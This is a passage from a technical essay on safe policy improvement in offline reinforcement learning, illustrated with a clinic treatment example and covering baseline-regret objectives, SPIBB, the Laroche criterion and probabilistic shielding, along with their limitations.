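The guarantee concerns the average return. Suppose a new policy raises the score by 1 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 4 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.5, so by this measure the policy is safe. The clinic can ask for more by requiring an improvement from every starting condition x:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} min_x [ V_π(x, ξ) − V_B(x, ξ) ],

where V_π(x, ξ) and V_B(x, ξ) are the returns of the new policy and the baseline for a patient who starts in condition x. The baseline's own score is still zero, so the earlier proof applies, and the chosen policy is no worse on average for any starting condition. If the 10% share a recorded condition, the new policy can leave their treatment alone and improve the average by 0.9. If nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest, no policy can treat them differently and this objective can't protect them.

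A harmful baseline also sets a low standard. In the bad model, a return of −9 counts as an improvement on −10 under the baseline-regret objective, and the definition of safety that Petrik and colleagues use does not rule out such a result.

An incomplete reward causes a subtler problem. Suppose the clinic's monthly score covers symptoms but not slow kidney damage. The omission affects both policies' scores, but it doesn't cancel in the comparison if the doctors who wrote the old rule had kidneys in mind. Their rule avoids the damage even though the score doesn't measure it, while a policy chosen only to maximize the score may not. The risk is greatest where the log has the most data, because that is where a baseline-relative method departs most readily from the old rule.

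All of this also assumes that the environment stays as it was when the clinic collected the log. If a new strain of the disease lowers both policies' returns by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. If it makes only the new treatment less effective, the true model may now lie outside Ξ, in which case the guarantee no longer holds, whatever confidence level was chosen beforehand. Researchers treat this as a separate problem. Chandak and colleagues, for example, studied safe policy improvement in changing environments in 2020.

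### Combining an estimate with a no-loss constraint

The baseline-regret objective uses the log only to decide which models are possible. The criterion of Laroche and colleagues also uses the estimated model P̂:

max_π ρ(π, P̂) subject to ρ(π, ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ζ for every ξ in Ξ.

Suppose the log points to the bad outcome but can't rule out the good one. The baseline-regret objective doesn't use this evidence and picks the rival. With ζ = 0, the combined criterion gives the rival a share of 10/11, or 91%, and the constant option the rest. This mixture returns exactly 10 if the outcome is good, the same as the baseline, and −8.18 if it is bad. The criterion gives up the guaranteed improvement of 1 in exchange for a better return in the model that looks more likely. At ζ = 1, the rival's share falls to 82%, with returns of 9 and −7.36. At ζ = 10, the constraint allows a 100% share for the constant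 option, and the criterion makes the same choice as max-min. The clinic should therefore set the tolerance ζ by how much of its present return it will risk on its estimate.

If a decision maker's only firm requirement is to do no worse than now, this criterion seems preferable to pure baseline regret, which guarantees a larger margin than they require. However, it is no easier to compute, because checking the constraint for a single policy requires the same NP-hard search for the worst model. SPIBB avoids that search, but Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that its policies are not optimal for the combined criterion.

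A designer can also combine the no-loss constraint with an absolute floor, but the two may conflict. In the example, a policy that never loses to the baseline must give the rival a share of at least 91%, so its worst-case return is at best −8.18. Such a policy can meet a floor of −8.5 but not one of −5. The baseline, at −10, meets neither floor. The proof of safety relies on the baseline being one of the candidates, so once a floor excludes it, there may be no policy that meets both requirements. In that case, the designer has to relax one of them or collect more data.

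### A limit on dangerous actions

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds an absolute limit to SPIBB in the form of a *shield*, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the optimization starts. The designer supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. From the log, the method computes an interval for each transition probability, with a margin of

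η = √[ log(2/δ_T) / (2N) ]

on either side of the estimate. N is the number of visits to the state-action pair, and δ_T is the total allowed failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. For every action in every state, the method then calculates the chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield keeps an action only if this chance exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the acceptable risk.

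The baseline may take some of the forbidden actions, so the method removes them from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves on this *shielded baseline*, and its guarantee is relative to that baseline, so the result can be worse than current practice. If the bad outcome in the three-policy example counts as an unsafe state, the shield forbids both the rival and the original baseline, leaving only the constant option. This option matches the shielded baseline, but if the outcome is good, it earns 10 less than the clinic did before. An organization that puts the absolute limit first should accept this, but it has to know that the guarantee no longer covers improvement over its current practice.

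The researchers tested the shield with SPIBB and with DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. They used random models, Wet Chicken, an icy eight-by-eight grid with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, with 1,000 repetitions each. With small logs, the shielded versions generally did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded results mostly converged. On Pac-Man, though, even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the unshielded average at every log size.

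These comparisons favor the shield in several ways. The shielded versions are told which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, information SPIBB normally doesn't have. The baselines took at least half of their actions at random, so removing dangerous moves easily improved them. On all four problems, unsafe states also carry a negative reward, so the shield and the reward both discourage entering them. Wet Chicken still involves a trade-off, because the reward grows as the boat nears the waterfall. The paper warns that a shield may block actions with high rewards and a small risk of failure.

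The theorem behind the shield assumes that every state has at least one action that passes, which is doubtful with small logs. The icy grid has up to 768 transitions, and at the paper's total failure probability of 10%, the margin exceeds 1 after four visits and is still about 0.22 after 100. Few actions could then show the 80% chance of reaching the goal safely that the paper's setting of θ = 0.2 requires. When no action passes, the method permits the one that comes closest and any others of nearly equal risk. This fallback is sensible, but the theorem does not cover it, and it probably accounts for much of what the shield did in the experiments where the shield helped most.

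Even when the theorem applies, it limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each one the agent can proceed carefully with no danger or take a shortcut with a 10% chance of an accident. A single shortcut followed by careful steps is safe 90% of the time, so at θ = 0.2 the shield permits the shortcut at every step. A policy that always takes it avoids an accident with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. According to the paper, the shield disregards past risk to keep the computation tractable. Limiting the risk of the whole run requires constraining the policy's total expected cost, where an accident has a cost of 1. Satija and colleagues added constraints of this kind to SPIBB in 2021.
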